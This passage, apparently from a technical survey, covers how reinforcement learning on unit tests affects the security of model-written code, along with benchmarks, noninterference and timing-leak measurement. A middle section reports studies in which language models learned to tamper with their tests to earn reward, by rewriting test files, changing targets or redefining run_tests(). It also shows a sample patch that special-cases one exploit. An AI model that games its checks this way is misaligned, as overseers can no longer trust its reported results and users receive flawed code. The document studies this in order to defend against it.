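Few studies measure the security of a model's code before and after training on tests alone. The clearest results come from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They mainly propose adding a security score to the reward, but for comparison they also trained models on the unit-test pass rate alone. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct at three sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

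They measured security on two sets of tasks. SafeSQL has 85 test tasks that call for database queries, where the danger is SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ has 164 test tasks with a wider range of weaknesses, including path traversal and command injection. A program counted as clean if a static detector, a tool that analyses code without running it, gave no warning. The last column of the table below is calculated from their scores by dividing the share of programs that both worked and were clean by the share that worked.

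| Tasks | Model size | Passes all unit tests | Clean | Clean among passing programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 49% → 3% |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60% → 86% | 46% → 8% | 45% → 7% |
| SafeSQL | 7B | 65% → 87% | 88% → 6% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 13% → 73% | 36% → 14% | 29% → 12% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28% → 77% | 34% → 28% | 39% → 27% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 30% → 78% | 39% → 35% | 37% → 37% |

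The 7B model's results on SecCodePLT+ look like the KL optimum. Many more programs worked after training, but the share of working programs that were clean stayed the same. Yao and colleagues found much the same with a requirement unrelated to security. They used a type checker to look for faults such as missing type annotations in solutions to algorithm puzzles. About 18% of the 7B model's working programs had no such faults, both before and after training.

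On SafeSQL, the 7B model wrote a working and clean program for 50 of the 85 tasks before training and for only three afterwards. It therefore stopped producing clean solutions for at least 47 tasks that it could already solve, so harder tasks that it learned to solve during training cannot explain the drop.

If all working programs earned the same reward and training reached the KL optimum, the ratio should not have collapsed. Pasting user input straight into a query may pass the tests more reliably than the safer method of sending the input separately, in which case the reward would indirectly favour the unsafe style. Alternatively, the model may have drifted towards one style on a few tasks and carried it over to the rest. The scores do not show which explanation is correct. Either way, developers cannot count on a property staying at its old level just because the tests do not check it.

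Some of the detector's warnings may also be false, because Yao and colleagues built it to miss as few weaknesses as possible and it uses rules of thumb to identify safe handling of input. Part of the fall could therefore come from a harmless change of style that triggers more warnings.

SecCodePLT+ also shows how an overall score can hide a decline. The share of the 3B model's programs that were both working and clean nearly doubled, from 11% to 21%, because many more of them worked. Over the same training, the clean share of its working programs fell from 39% to 27%. The second figure is the one that shows whether training has made working code safer.

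Single-run tests can catch SQL injection, and Yao and colleagues added such tests to the reward alongside the ordinary ones. After this training, 89% of the 7B model's SafeSQL programs were clean, compared with 6% after training on the ordinary tests alone. On SecCodePLT+, the figures were 47% and 35%. The collapse on SafeSQL therefore resulted from incomplete tests.

No one appears to have published a measurement of noninterference before and after training. Neither set of tasks in this study tests whether a program's replies depend on a secret. Later work tends to compare rewards that already include security. For example, in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained models with six such rewards, each giving half its weight to a security score.

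### Exploiting a test and being unconstrained by it

A model can also raise its score by tampering with the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment to measure this, based on a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and one with the test, and can edit both. It is supposed to fill in a correct expression, but it can cheat by rewriting the test so that it always passes or by changing the target to a number that is easier to reach.

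The training reward depended almost entirely on whether the test file reported success, with a small addition for correct formatting. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle, without showing the result to the model. They counted an answer as reward hacking if it passed the test but did not solve the puzzle.

Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the actual game. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating on about 60% of puzzles, always by changing the target.

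The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The researchers kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter training data, so about 1.2% of the remaining examples were cheats. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, several began cheating within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a cheating rate of 96% in the final evaluation, almost entirely by rewriting the test file. Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same training.

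When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating stayed close to zero. The starting model therefore made a large difference under the same reward. Changing the reward can also matter. *Right in the Right Way* reports that on Countdown-Code, with cheats in 10% of the example solutions, training on the test result alone quickly led to cheating, while adding a second reward for resembling the examples kept it low.

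The habit also carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with some tests visible and others hidden. A separate model judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests used a trick to pass, such as returning the expected values directly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of tricks rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after.

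Khalifa and colleagues also cite an experiment on LeetCode problems. The training software checked answers by calling a function named `run_tests()`, and a model could replace the tests by defining its own `run_tests()` in its answer. Qwen3-4B tried this in about 0.1% of its answers before training. After 200 steps of GRPO, about 79% of its answers passed only because they had replaced the tests. Another 14% solved the problem correctly and replaced the tests anyway. When the researchers closed the loophole and trained the same model on the same problems, it cheated in almost none of its answers.

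A leaky reset function earns its reward by queuing the right mail and returning the right status, which is what the developer wanted the tests to check. The leak contributes nothing to the score. Removing the unwanted part of a program and rerunning the tests distinguishes this case from one where the program cheats the tests. If `reset_leaky` is changed to give everyone the neutral reply, it still passes. A version that never sends mail and passes by redefining `number_of_queued_mails()` to return whatever the test expects will fail once the redefinition is removed.

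An exploit raises the reward whenever the model would otherwise have failed, so training directly favours it. A leak that doesn't change the score becomes more common only because it occurs in programs that work, or because leaky code happens to pass more often. The five-test suite from earlier is an intermediate case, because the leak does raise the score but the program is only doing what a badly chosen test requires.

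The remedies differ as well. In Countdown-Code, every cheat involves editing a file, so comparing the files before and after can detect it. Khalifa and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty for each detected cheat brought the cheating rate below 20% while the model kept improving at the real game. Locking the test files or keeping some tests hidden also makes cheating harder. None of these measures affects `reset_leaky`, which edits no test and would pass hidden tests of the same kind.

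Khalifa and colleagues point out that a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because of an ordinary mistake rather than cheating. They therefore looked for signs of cheating in the code itself.

The filter left cheats in the fine-tuning data because it kept any program that passed the test. A filter based on the two reset tests would keep leaky programs for the same reason. A model fine-tuned on the filtered programs may then start reinforcement learning with a greater tendency to write leaks.

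### Requirements on programs and on the agents that write them

Reinforcement learning can use rewards that don't come from tests. GRPO requires only a number for each finished program, which can be any function of the program's text. Suppose a perfect checker gave 1 to programs that pass both tests and satisfy noninterference, and 0 to all others. In the group of eight from earlier, the single secure program would get an advantage of about +2.6, and the other seven, including the three leaky ones, would each get about −0.4. The same update rule would then make the model less likely to write leaky programs.

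Noninterference is undecidable in general, so no checker can decide it correctly for every program. A designer has to use an approximation that compares runs, analyses the code or requires a proof. Unit-test rewards miss violations of noninterference because they score each run separately, and replacing the scoring method can fix this without changing the learning algorithm.

The reset function and the model that writes it have separate runs. Each run of the model starts with a task and ends with a finished program. Noninterference is defined by comparing runs of the reset function. But "every reset function that the model writes satisfies noninterference" is a trace property of the model, because the text of a single finished program determines whether that program leaks.

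Some researchers use hyperproperties as requirements on the trained agent's own behaviour. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives the example of a firefighter robot and a medic robot on a small grid. The firefighter must put out every fire and the medic must reach every victim. They have to stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. Whether the medic's path is acceptable depends on the firefighter's, so one cannot judge either path alone.

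The method turns such a requirement into a reward in three steps:

1. The designer writes the requirement in HyperLTL, a logic for statements about several runs. In the example, it states that for every path of the firefighter there is a suitable path for the medic.
2. The software replaces "there is a suitable path" with a function that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's. Logicians call this step Skolemization.
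3. A scoring rule measures how well the resulting paths meet the requirement, or how badly they violate it. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses this number as its reward.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method on planning problems and standard puzzles, and report that it handled complex requirements better than the alternatives they chose. Their work shows that reinforcement learning can use a reward that compares runs, but these runs are the agents' movements, and the agents do not write programs.

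Security requirements can also apply to an agent's behaviour. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) includes a version of noninterference for planning, which concerns whether an intruder can affect another agent by changing its own behaviour. A similar rule for a coding agent might be that its messages to users must not depend on passwords stored in the repository. An agent could follow that rule in every session and still write `reset_leaky`, because the rule covers only what the agent reveals while it works, not what its programs reveal when run.

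## Measuring how often code that passes its tests is insecure

An evaluator can estimate how often a model writes functions like `reset_leaky` by scoring the same programs on whether they work and whether they are secure, then reporting the share of working programs that are secure. Several research groups and one security company publish roughly this kind of score. They test mostly for weaknesses that a single run can expose, so their figures are better evidence of missing security tests than of leaks like the one in `reset_leaky`.

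### The share of working programs that are secure

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, defined two rates that later studies have adopted. The first, func@1, is the probability that a program passes the tests of its function. The second, func-sec@1, is the probability that it passes both those tests and the security tests. Two measures follow from them:

gap = func@1 − func-sec@1

secure among functional = func-sec@1 / func@1

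The toy example of training on the reset function shows why the choice matters. The table compares the starting point of that training with the optimum under a KL penalty.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 50% | about 100% |
| Works and is secure | 12.5% | 25% |
| Gap | 37.5 points | 75 points |
| Secure among functional | 25% | 25% |

The model now writes twice as many secure programs, but the gap has also doubled, so either figure could mislead if reported alone. Only the last row shows that the ratio of secure to leaky programs has not changed.

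*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared successive versions of seven model families. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working programs 69% of the time, 31 points more often than it wrote programs that were both working and secure. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote working programs 94% of the time, and the gap was 28 points, not a statistically significant change from 31. But the share of working programs that were secure rose from 55% to about 70%.

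The secure share can also mislead when it is reported without func@1. Peng and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7b, a small open model, before and after SafeCoder, a fine-tuning method meant to make code more secure. The secure share of working programs rose slightly, from 45% to 48%, but func@1 fell from 31% to 15%, so the model wrote about half as many programs that both worked and were secure. Earlier evaluations missed this loss because they measured function on one set of tasks and security on another. A model can score well on both sets by solving algorithm puzzles and avoiding code that touches a file or a database.

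Both rates also exist for more than one attempt. If an evaluator samples n programs for a task and b of them are both working and secure, the probability that k of the samples include at least one such program is

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 good programs among 100, this comes to 10% for one attempt, 67% for ten and 99.9% for fifty. A developer who accepts the first answer should look at k = 1. Larger values matter to someone designing a reward, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen secure programs that the model sometimes writes. Santos de Moura and colleagues found three families whose middle version had a wider gap than the first at k = 50 but not at k = 1. They suggest that those models had stopped producing any secure solution for some tasks.

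### Choices that move the number

A benchmark task must involve an operation that can be implemented insecurely, and must state clearly what a working program does. One task in CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, asks for a function that takes a web address and a domain, and returns the address if it lies within the domain or the domain's home page otherwise. Peng and colleagues wrote two reference solutions. The insecure one checks only whether the host name ends with "example.com", so it accepts "attack-example.com", which anyone could register. The secure one also requires a dot before the domain. Both handle "music.example.com" correctly and pass the functional test, but only the secure one passes the security test. The secure solution also shows that the task can be completed without the vulnerability.

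The prompt in this example does not mention attackers. Peng and colleagues deliberately left out such hints to imitate a user who knows little about security. They also measured the effect of adding the sentence "Your code should be secure and should NOT contain any vulnerability". The models date from 2024, so the levels are out of date, but the direction of the changes is still informative. The last column is calculated from the other two.

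| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure among functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.4% → 75.2% | 44.5% → 48.2% | 59% → 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73.8% → 71.6% | 43.2% → 47.1% | 59% → 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% → 68.2% | 35.3% → 36.2% | 50% → 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.8% → 65.8% | 39.6% → 36.9% | 55% → 56% |

The reminder raised the share of working programs that were secure for all four models, but it broke so many of Llama's programs that fewer of them both worked and were secure. *RealSec-bench* (2026), which tests models on code from real repositories, likewise found that security prompts helped some models but made other models' code less functional. A prompt for the reset function that said "do not reveal whether an account exists" would help more than a general reminder, since it practically gives the model the answer.

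The measured rate of insecure code depends at least as much on how security is judged as on the prompt. Older benchmarks scanned the program text for known insecure patterns, whereas newer ones run the program on an attack and check the outcome. Scanners can miss weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite a case in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of a set of programs by GitHub Copilot, while people who inspected the same programs found it in 74%. Scanners can also raise false alarms, which may partly explain low rates of clean code. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) used Bandit, a scanner for Python, on code from two small models. Only 5–10% of the programs drew no warning, although the models produced working code for 57–72% of the prompts.

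Attack tests have the opposite bias. A program that resists the one or two attacks in a test may be vulnerable to another, so the share of programs that such a benchmark rates "secure" is best read as an upper limit.

The average rate of insecure code depends on a benchmark's mix of weaknesses and programming languages. In the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues, one weakness was careless checking of cryptographic signatures. On those tasks, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of working Python programs, though the same models wrote both. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm when decoding a signed token, so almost every Python program named one. The insecure Go programs accepted any algorithm of a certain type. A benchmark with more Python tasks would have made the models look safer at checking signatures.

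### Results on benchmarks with attack tests

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve generated code, lists several benchmarks that test the same programs for both function and security. BaxBench, SecRepoBench and SusVibes date from 2025, and SecCodeBench-V2 and Last Secure Code from 2026. The table lists them alongside CWEval.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Languages | How it judges security |
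|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | 119 | C, C++, Go, JavaScript, Python | Attack inputs |
| BaxBench | 392 | Several | Exploits against whole web back ends |
| SecRepoBench | 318 | C, C++ | Security tests alongside the repository's own tests |
| SusVibes | 186 | Python | Security tests |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | 98 | Java, C, Python, Go, JavaScript | Exploits, with a model as judge in some cases |
| Last Secure Code | 450 | Seven languages | Hidden security tests |

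The most detailed recent results come from CWEval. Santos de Moura and colleagues had 32 models each generate 100 programs per task, a total of 380,800 programs, using prompts that did not mention security. Among the newest flagship models in the study, the share of all programs that passed their functional tests but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This means that at least 13% of the GPT-5.6 Sol programs that passed were insecure.

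Every model family had a significantly smaller gap in its newest version than in its first for at least one value of k, but none had closed it. The improvement did not depend on whether a company publishes its model's weights. Cheaper models were often no worse than the flagships of the same generation, but in eight of the nine comparisons with a significant difference, the cheaper model had the larger gap. The study includes no models from the Claude family or the GPT-6 generation. An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, which introduced the gap as a measure, found that Claude Sonnet's gap narrowed over four versions.

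Models improved much more on some weaknesses than on others. OpenAI's earlier flagship models often wrote code vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, but its later ones never did. Almost every model kept writing programs open to log injection, in which an attacker forges log entries by including a line break in a message. The Python programs copied the message into the log unchanged.

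Some newer models also introduced weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided. In a text-search task, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that used a plain text search. Code from their newest flagship models treats the caller's search term as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, which lets an attacker supply a pattern that takes extremely long to evaluate. The newer code is arguably more capable, and it passes the functional tests just as well.

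BaxBench tests models on writing complete back-end applications, then runs exploits against the ones that work. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues' summary of the original result, exploits succeeded against around half of the working applications. *RealSec-bench* reports that no model in its evaluation produced code that was both correct and secure more than 6% of the time on a first attempt. This func-sec rate may reflect how hard it is to write any working code for those repositories. Without func@1, the rate of functionally correct code on a first attempt, readers can't calculate what share of the working programs was secure.

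*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scenarios drawn from Alibaba's production code. Security experts wrote the exploits and reviewed each one twice. Where fixed tests cannot determine whether a weakness is present, a language model judges the program. This lets the benchmark cover more kinds of weaknesses, but the model's verdicts are less reproducible.

### Veracode's surveys

The figures that appear most often in the news come from Veracode, a company that sells security scanners. In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model completes 80 functions, five for every combination of four languages and four weaknesses. The prompts do not mention security, and Veracode checks the results with its own scanner. It also checks whether the code is syntactically valid, but does not test whether it works. A function that does nothing could pass the scan,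 so the scores do not measure how often working code is secure.

The average stayed near 55% for a year. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported 56% in July, with GPT-5.5 highest at 68%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since 2025, to an average of 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%, which Veracode compared with a "previous high of 68%". But Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. If the October survey still used 80 tasks with one attempt at each, the one-point lead over GPT-5 Mini amounts to less than one task.

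The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), the blogger Jeroen Vonk checked the arithmetic and found that the results by weakness do not add up to the headline figure. The table extends his comparison back to the spring.

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
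| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Published average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Each weakness has 20 tasks, so the mean of the four rates should equal the published overall average if both cover the same models. Between July and October, the mean rose by about one point, while the published average rose by six. The breakdown may cover more models than the published average does, but Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post. The number of models also grew from 11 to 18, so part of the increase may come from stronger new models rather than from improvement within a model family.

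Vonk points out that Veracode has a commercial interest in the conclusion as well. In its October post, Veracode argues that a mid-priced model combined with its scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. This interest does not make Veracode's measurements wrong, and its log injection results agree with CWEval's. On cross-site scripting, CWEval found far better results for the OpenAI flagships than Veracode's average, but the two surveys use different tasks, judges and models, so these results do not contradict each other.

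### Patches that satisfy a test and leave the flaw

The benchmarks described so far ask models to write new code. Repairing a known vulnerability is a more demanding check of how useful tests are, because the model can often see the failing test. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet studied such repairs at the password manager company 1Password. They began in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and chose six serious vulnerabilities that had become public between late March and mid-May, too recently for the models to have learned the official patches. The six affect Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Apache ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI.

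In some attempts, the model could submit only one patch. In others, it could revise its patch after feedback from a validator, or explore freely. The researchers could give the model a script that reproduces the vulnerability, so that it could check its work. They also varied the instructions, sometimes giving the model incomplete or wrong information. Both models then graded every patch in a fresh session, and people reviewed cases where the two disagreed. The researchers excluded attempts in which a model had looked up the official patch.

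A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known path to the exploit and did not wrongly change anything else. Mierczuk and colleagues report a low success rate for both models. Many patches closed only some of the vulnerable paths. Others added fragile guard code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place.

Suppose a developer discovers the leak in `reset_leaky` by submitting bo@example.org, and gives a model a script that repeats this request and checks for a neutral reply. The following patch makes the script succeed:

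```
reset_patched(email, accounts):
    if email == "bo@example.org":
        if email in accounts:
            queue_mail(email)
        return 200, "if this address has an account, a link is on its way"
    return reset_leaky(email, accounts)
```

Real guard code is usually less blatant, but it also fails because it blocks the known attack without fixing the behaviour that made the attack possible. A reward based only on rerunning one published exploit would give such a patch the maximum score.

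The study covers only six vulnerabilities, and the researchers picked ones with complicated official patches, so its success rate should not be applied to routine repairs. Language models also did most of the grading. The observation about guard code is more useful to a reward designer than any overall percentage, because it describes how a program can pass a security test without meeting the requirement behind it.

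### Single-run attacks and the argument about hyperproperties

A suitable test could catch nearly all the weaknesses above in one run. A single request shows whether a redirect accepts "attack-example.com", and one log file shows whether an attacker can forge an entry. CWEval measures time only to check whether a program finishes within a limit. This detects programs that an attacker can stall, but not programs whose running time depends on a secret.

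The gap on these benchmarks is therefore evidence that functional tests leave out security. It does not affect the proof that single-run tests cannot isolate `reset_leaky`, and it does not show how often models write such programs.

These benchmarks also cannot show that training on tests caused the gap, because they only measure finished models. Veracode's spring update proposes this explanation, but it also points to the many old, insecure habits in public code. Separating the two explanations requires measuring the same model before and after training, as Yao and colleagues did for SQL injection.

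A benchmark could also count a leaky program as secure. If the benchmark's security tests attack the reset function with SQL commands and malformed addresses, `reset_leaky` passes them all and adds to the "secure among functional" share.

### The thin evidence from comparing runs

No established benchmark appears to run generated programs with the same public inputs but different secrets, then score whether an observer could tell the runs apart. Smaller efforts may do so, and a relevant test may be listed under a broad category. For example, *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) pairs 38 programs and program parts with functional and exploit tests, including exploits of authentication weaknesses. These could include account enumeration, but the category name does not establish that any test compares the replies for known and unknown accounts.

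The nearest work on timing examines either models' knowledge or code by people. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, includes a question about a C function that looks for duplicates in a secret array. The function avoids branches in the obvious places, but it contains this condition:

```
(elements[i] == elements[j]) && (i != j)
```

In C, the program evaluates the second half of such a condition only if the first half is true. The number of steps therefore depends on whether the two secret elements are equal, so the correct answer is that the function leaks through timing. A model that answers correctly can recognise this leak in someone else's code when asked. QuArch does not measure whether it avoids the same mistake when asked only for a working function.

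Cryptographers already have tools that can detect timing leaks. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) applies them to digital signature schemes that are candidates for a US standard. One test program creates a key pair, marks the secret key, signs a random message and then removes the mark. The tool, TIMECOP, detects branches and memory addresses that depend on the marked data. It needs only one execution because it tracks the secret through the program's steps, so it shares the limits of taint analysis. An evaluator could test signature code written by a language model in the same way.

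Even a small measurement would provide new information about web code. An evaluator could ask a model for 100 password-reset functions without mentioning enumeration, keep those that pass the two functional tests, and put each through the pair of runs that exposes `reset_leaky`. If 80 functions passed the functional tests and 20 of them gave identical replies in both runs, the secure share would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Like the scores from attack tests, this would be an upper limit, and it would describe only one task. A general figure would require many more tasks, such as login forms, search pages and file downloads, because results for one task reveal little about another.

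## Using comparisons of paired runs as the reward

A paired-run test runs a program twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. The program fails if the observer could tell the two runs apart. A designer can keep the unit tests and lower the reward for any program that fails a pair, so that `reset_leaky` earns less than `reset_secure`. Whether this also works for subtler leaks depends mostly on which secrets the designer tries.

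### Running a pair

For each generated program, the training software goes through six steps:

1. Pick a public input, such as an email address.
2. Draw two secrets, such as two account tables.
3. Reset the sandbox to a fixed state, including the database, the mail queue, the clock and the random seed.
4. Run the program with one secret and record everything the observer sees.
5. Reset the sandbox to the same state and run the program with the other secret.
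6. Compare the two records, and subtract reward if they differ.

For the reset function and an observer who only reads replies, this takes a few lines:

```
paired_test(reset, email, table_1, table_2, seed):
    restore_sandbox(seed)
    seen_1 = reset(email, table_1)
    restore_sandbox(seed)
    seen_2 = reset(email, table_2)
    return seen_1 == seen_2
```

The function returns its status and text, so the comparison covers both. With the address in only one of the tables, `reset_leaky` fails and `reset_secure` passes. The reward for a program y is then

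R(y) = r(y) − λ · d(y)

where r(y) is the share of unit tests passed, d(y) is 1 if any pair differed and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The unit tests are still necessary, because a function that never sends mail and always returns the same sentence passes every pair. The penalty must also outweigh anything a leak can gain elsewhere. In the five-test suite that required "no such account" for unknown addresses, the leaky version scored 0.2 more than the secure one, so a penalty of 0.1 would leave it ahead.

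It is much better to draw one account table at random and make the other by adding or removing the address being tested than to draw both tables independently. If the software filled each table with 1,000 addresses drawn at random from a billion, the chance that exactly one table contained a given address would be about two in a million. `reset_leaky` would then almost always answer "no such account" in both runs and pass.

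Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) built their pairs this way in *Testing Noninterference, Quickly*. They generated one random starting state and varied only its secret parts, because two independently generated states would almost never agree on the public parts. They tested a simple simulated computer that labels data as public or secret to stop leaks, after deliberately putting bugs into its rules. They used QuickCheck, a random testing tool, to generate small programs for this computer and search for pairs of runs that exposed a bug.

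The results depended heavily on how they generated the programs. When QuickCheck chose instructions uniformly at random, the average program ran for less than one step before it stopped, and five minutes of testing per bug exposed only four of six bugs. When it chose instructions that would not crash the machine, it found all six. For one bug, the average time to find it fell from 83 seconds to under a millisecond, even though the better method ran about a seventh as many tests per second. The reset function has the same problem on a small scale. Most random strings are not valid email addresses, so both runs would return the same error message and comparing them would reveal nothing.

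Resetting the sandbox between runs prevents false alarms. Without a reset, a function that accepts one request per address per hour would return "too many requests" in the second run, whatever the tables contain. But some leaks appear only after several requests. A function might return the same neutral reply to every first request, then answer a repeated request with "a link is already on its way" only if the account exists. Some runs should therefore include several requests in a row, with no reset until the run ends.

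Both runs in a pair should use the same random seed, but the seed should change from pair to pair, or the comparison could miss a program that leaks only for certain random numbers. Crashes and timeouts should count as visible outputs. Hriţcu and colleagues compare only runs that finish normally, which suited their purpose, but a reward with the same rule would miss a program that reveals an account's existence by crashing.

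### Timing the reply

To catch the timing difference in `reset_secure`, the software has to run the function many times with each table and check whether the two sets of times differ by more than chance would explain. Simply adding the response time to the two records would not work, because two measurements almost always differ, even on identical inputs.

A small tool called dudect does this for cryptographic code. Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, in *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (2017), describe a method that needs no model of the hardware and fits in about 300 lines of C. The tool measures the running time for two classes of input and computes Welch's t, a standard statistic for comparing two averages:

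t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m is the average time for each class, v is the variance and n is the number of measurements. If there is a real difference, t keeps growing with more measurements. On the tool's page, Reparaz and colleagues treat a value above 5 as a very likely leak, and a value above 10 as even stronger evidence. An ordinary byte-by-byte password comparison reached a t of 1,271 after 370,000 measurements. An encryption routine with a deliberate leak looked harmless after 10,000 measurements, with a t of 0.36, but passed 10 after about 20,000. A constant-time comparison stayed below 3 for 70 million measurements.

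Using timing as a reward can require a very large number of measurements. Suppose queueing a mail adds 50 microseconds to a reply whose duration has a standard deviation of one millisecond. Then t reaches 10 only after about 80,000 runs with each table, or 160,000 runs for one program. Li and colleagues scored 1,024 programs in every training cycle, so a cycle would take about 164 million runs if every task needed this much testing. Secure programs need the most runs, because dudect never stops on them by itself and the designer has to set a limit.

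Some leaks are easier to measure. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) built a web server that checks whether a username exists and hashes the password only if it does, so known users wait longer. An attacker could use this difference to learn whether a particular person has an account, as with the reset function. Detecting the difference took about 1,500 measurements on the same machine, 1,200 on a local network and 7,000 over a short-distance internet connection. Between continents, 10,000 measurements were too noisy to give a usable estimate of the leak.

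Dunsche and colleagues also describe weaknesses in dudect's statistics. Because the t-test compares averages, it can miss a leak that changes only the spread. For example, if a function always takes 10 milliseconds for known addresses but takes 5 or 15 with equal probability for unknown ones, the averages are equal, but a single reply reveals which kind of address it was. A test that compares entire distributions can catch this. CRoCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test as dudect's option for this.

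Measurements can also influence each other. An earlier tool reported a leak in the encryption library mbedTLS that its developers could not find in the code. Dunsche and colleagues found strong correlations between successive measurements, which probably caused the false alarm. Their method accounts for such correlations and lets the user set a threshold, Δ, below which a difference does not count. In one experiment, the true leak was about 20 processor cycles. With Δ at 5 cycles, the method detected the leak in 92% of trials with 1,826 measurements each. With Δ at 40, it raised an alarm in only 11%, close to their chosen false-alarm rate of 10%.

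The right threshold for a timing difference depends on the observer. Dunsche and colleagues cite one view that differences under 100 nanoseconds are too small to exploit over a local network, and another that a single clock cycle can be detectable there. The false-alarm rate matters too, since each false alarm takes reward away from a secure program. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* describes a set-up with a false-alarm rate of 9% and about 210,000 measurements per test. To reduce noise, the set-up ran the code directly on the hardware instead of in Docker containers. Training software usually runs many sandboxes side by side on shared machines, which adds noise.

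Counting the program's instructions avoids most of this noise. *DifFuzz* (Nilizadeh, Noller and Păsăreanu, 2018) does this for Java programs. It runs two copies of a program, gives both the same public value but different secrets, and counts the bytecode instructions each copy executes. It then changes the inputs repeatedly to make the difference as large as possible. On a password check that stops at the first wrong character, it found the worst case, a difference of 47 instructions, within 69 seconds. It found no difference in a repaired version after half an hour.

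Instruction counts miss timing differences introduced by the hardware and the compiler. Reparaz and colleagues describe a small program that ran in variable time when compiled without optimisation. With optimisation, a few million measurements on the same laptop showed no leak. A reward based on instruction counts therefore suits an observer who cannot measure small timing differences, but a stricter reward requires timing the compiled program.

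By either method, `reset_secure` may now lose reward, because it does extra work for known addresses. A version that would pass is:

```
reset_uniform(email):
    queue_job(email)
    return 200, "if this address has an account, a link is on its way"
```

A background process later looks up the address and sends the mail. The function never reads the account table, so its reply and number of steps cannot depend on the table's contents. The unit tests need a small change so that they wait for the background process before counting the mails.

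### How often random pairs find a rare leak

A single well-chosen pair exposes `reset_leaky`, but other programs leak only for a few secrets. Suppose a program gives one reply for a share q of all secrets and another reply for the rest. A random pair exposes the leak if exactly one of its two secrets falls in that share:

p = 2q(1 − q)

The chance that at least one of m independent pairs exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^m.

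| Share of secrets with a different reply | Chance per pair | Chance in 1,000 pairs | Pairs for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | almost 100% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 86% | 347 |
| 1 in 65,536 | 0.003% | 3% | about 22,700 |

The last row describes a 16-bit secret, such as a short identification number, with one value that triggers the leak. The 22,700 pairs require about 45,400 runs. Running the program once with every possible secret takes 65,536 runs and shows for certain whether it leaks on that public input, so random pairs are a poor choice for a secret this small. Neither approach is feasible for a 64-bit secret, where an even chance of finding the leak would take about six billion billion pairs.

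A leak that affects one secret in 65,536 would reveal very little to an attacker who encounters secrets at random, but the affected secret might belong to the attacker's target. The trigger can also be part of the public input. If the reset function reveals whether an account exists only when the address is typed with a certain unusual capitalisation, random tests are unlikely to try it, but anyone who has read the source code can use it on every account.

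### Searching for pairs that matter

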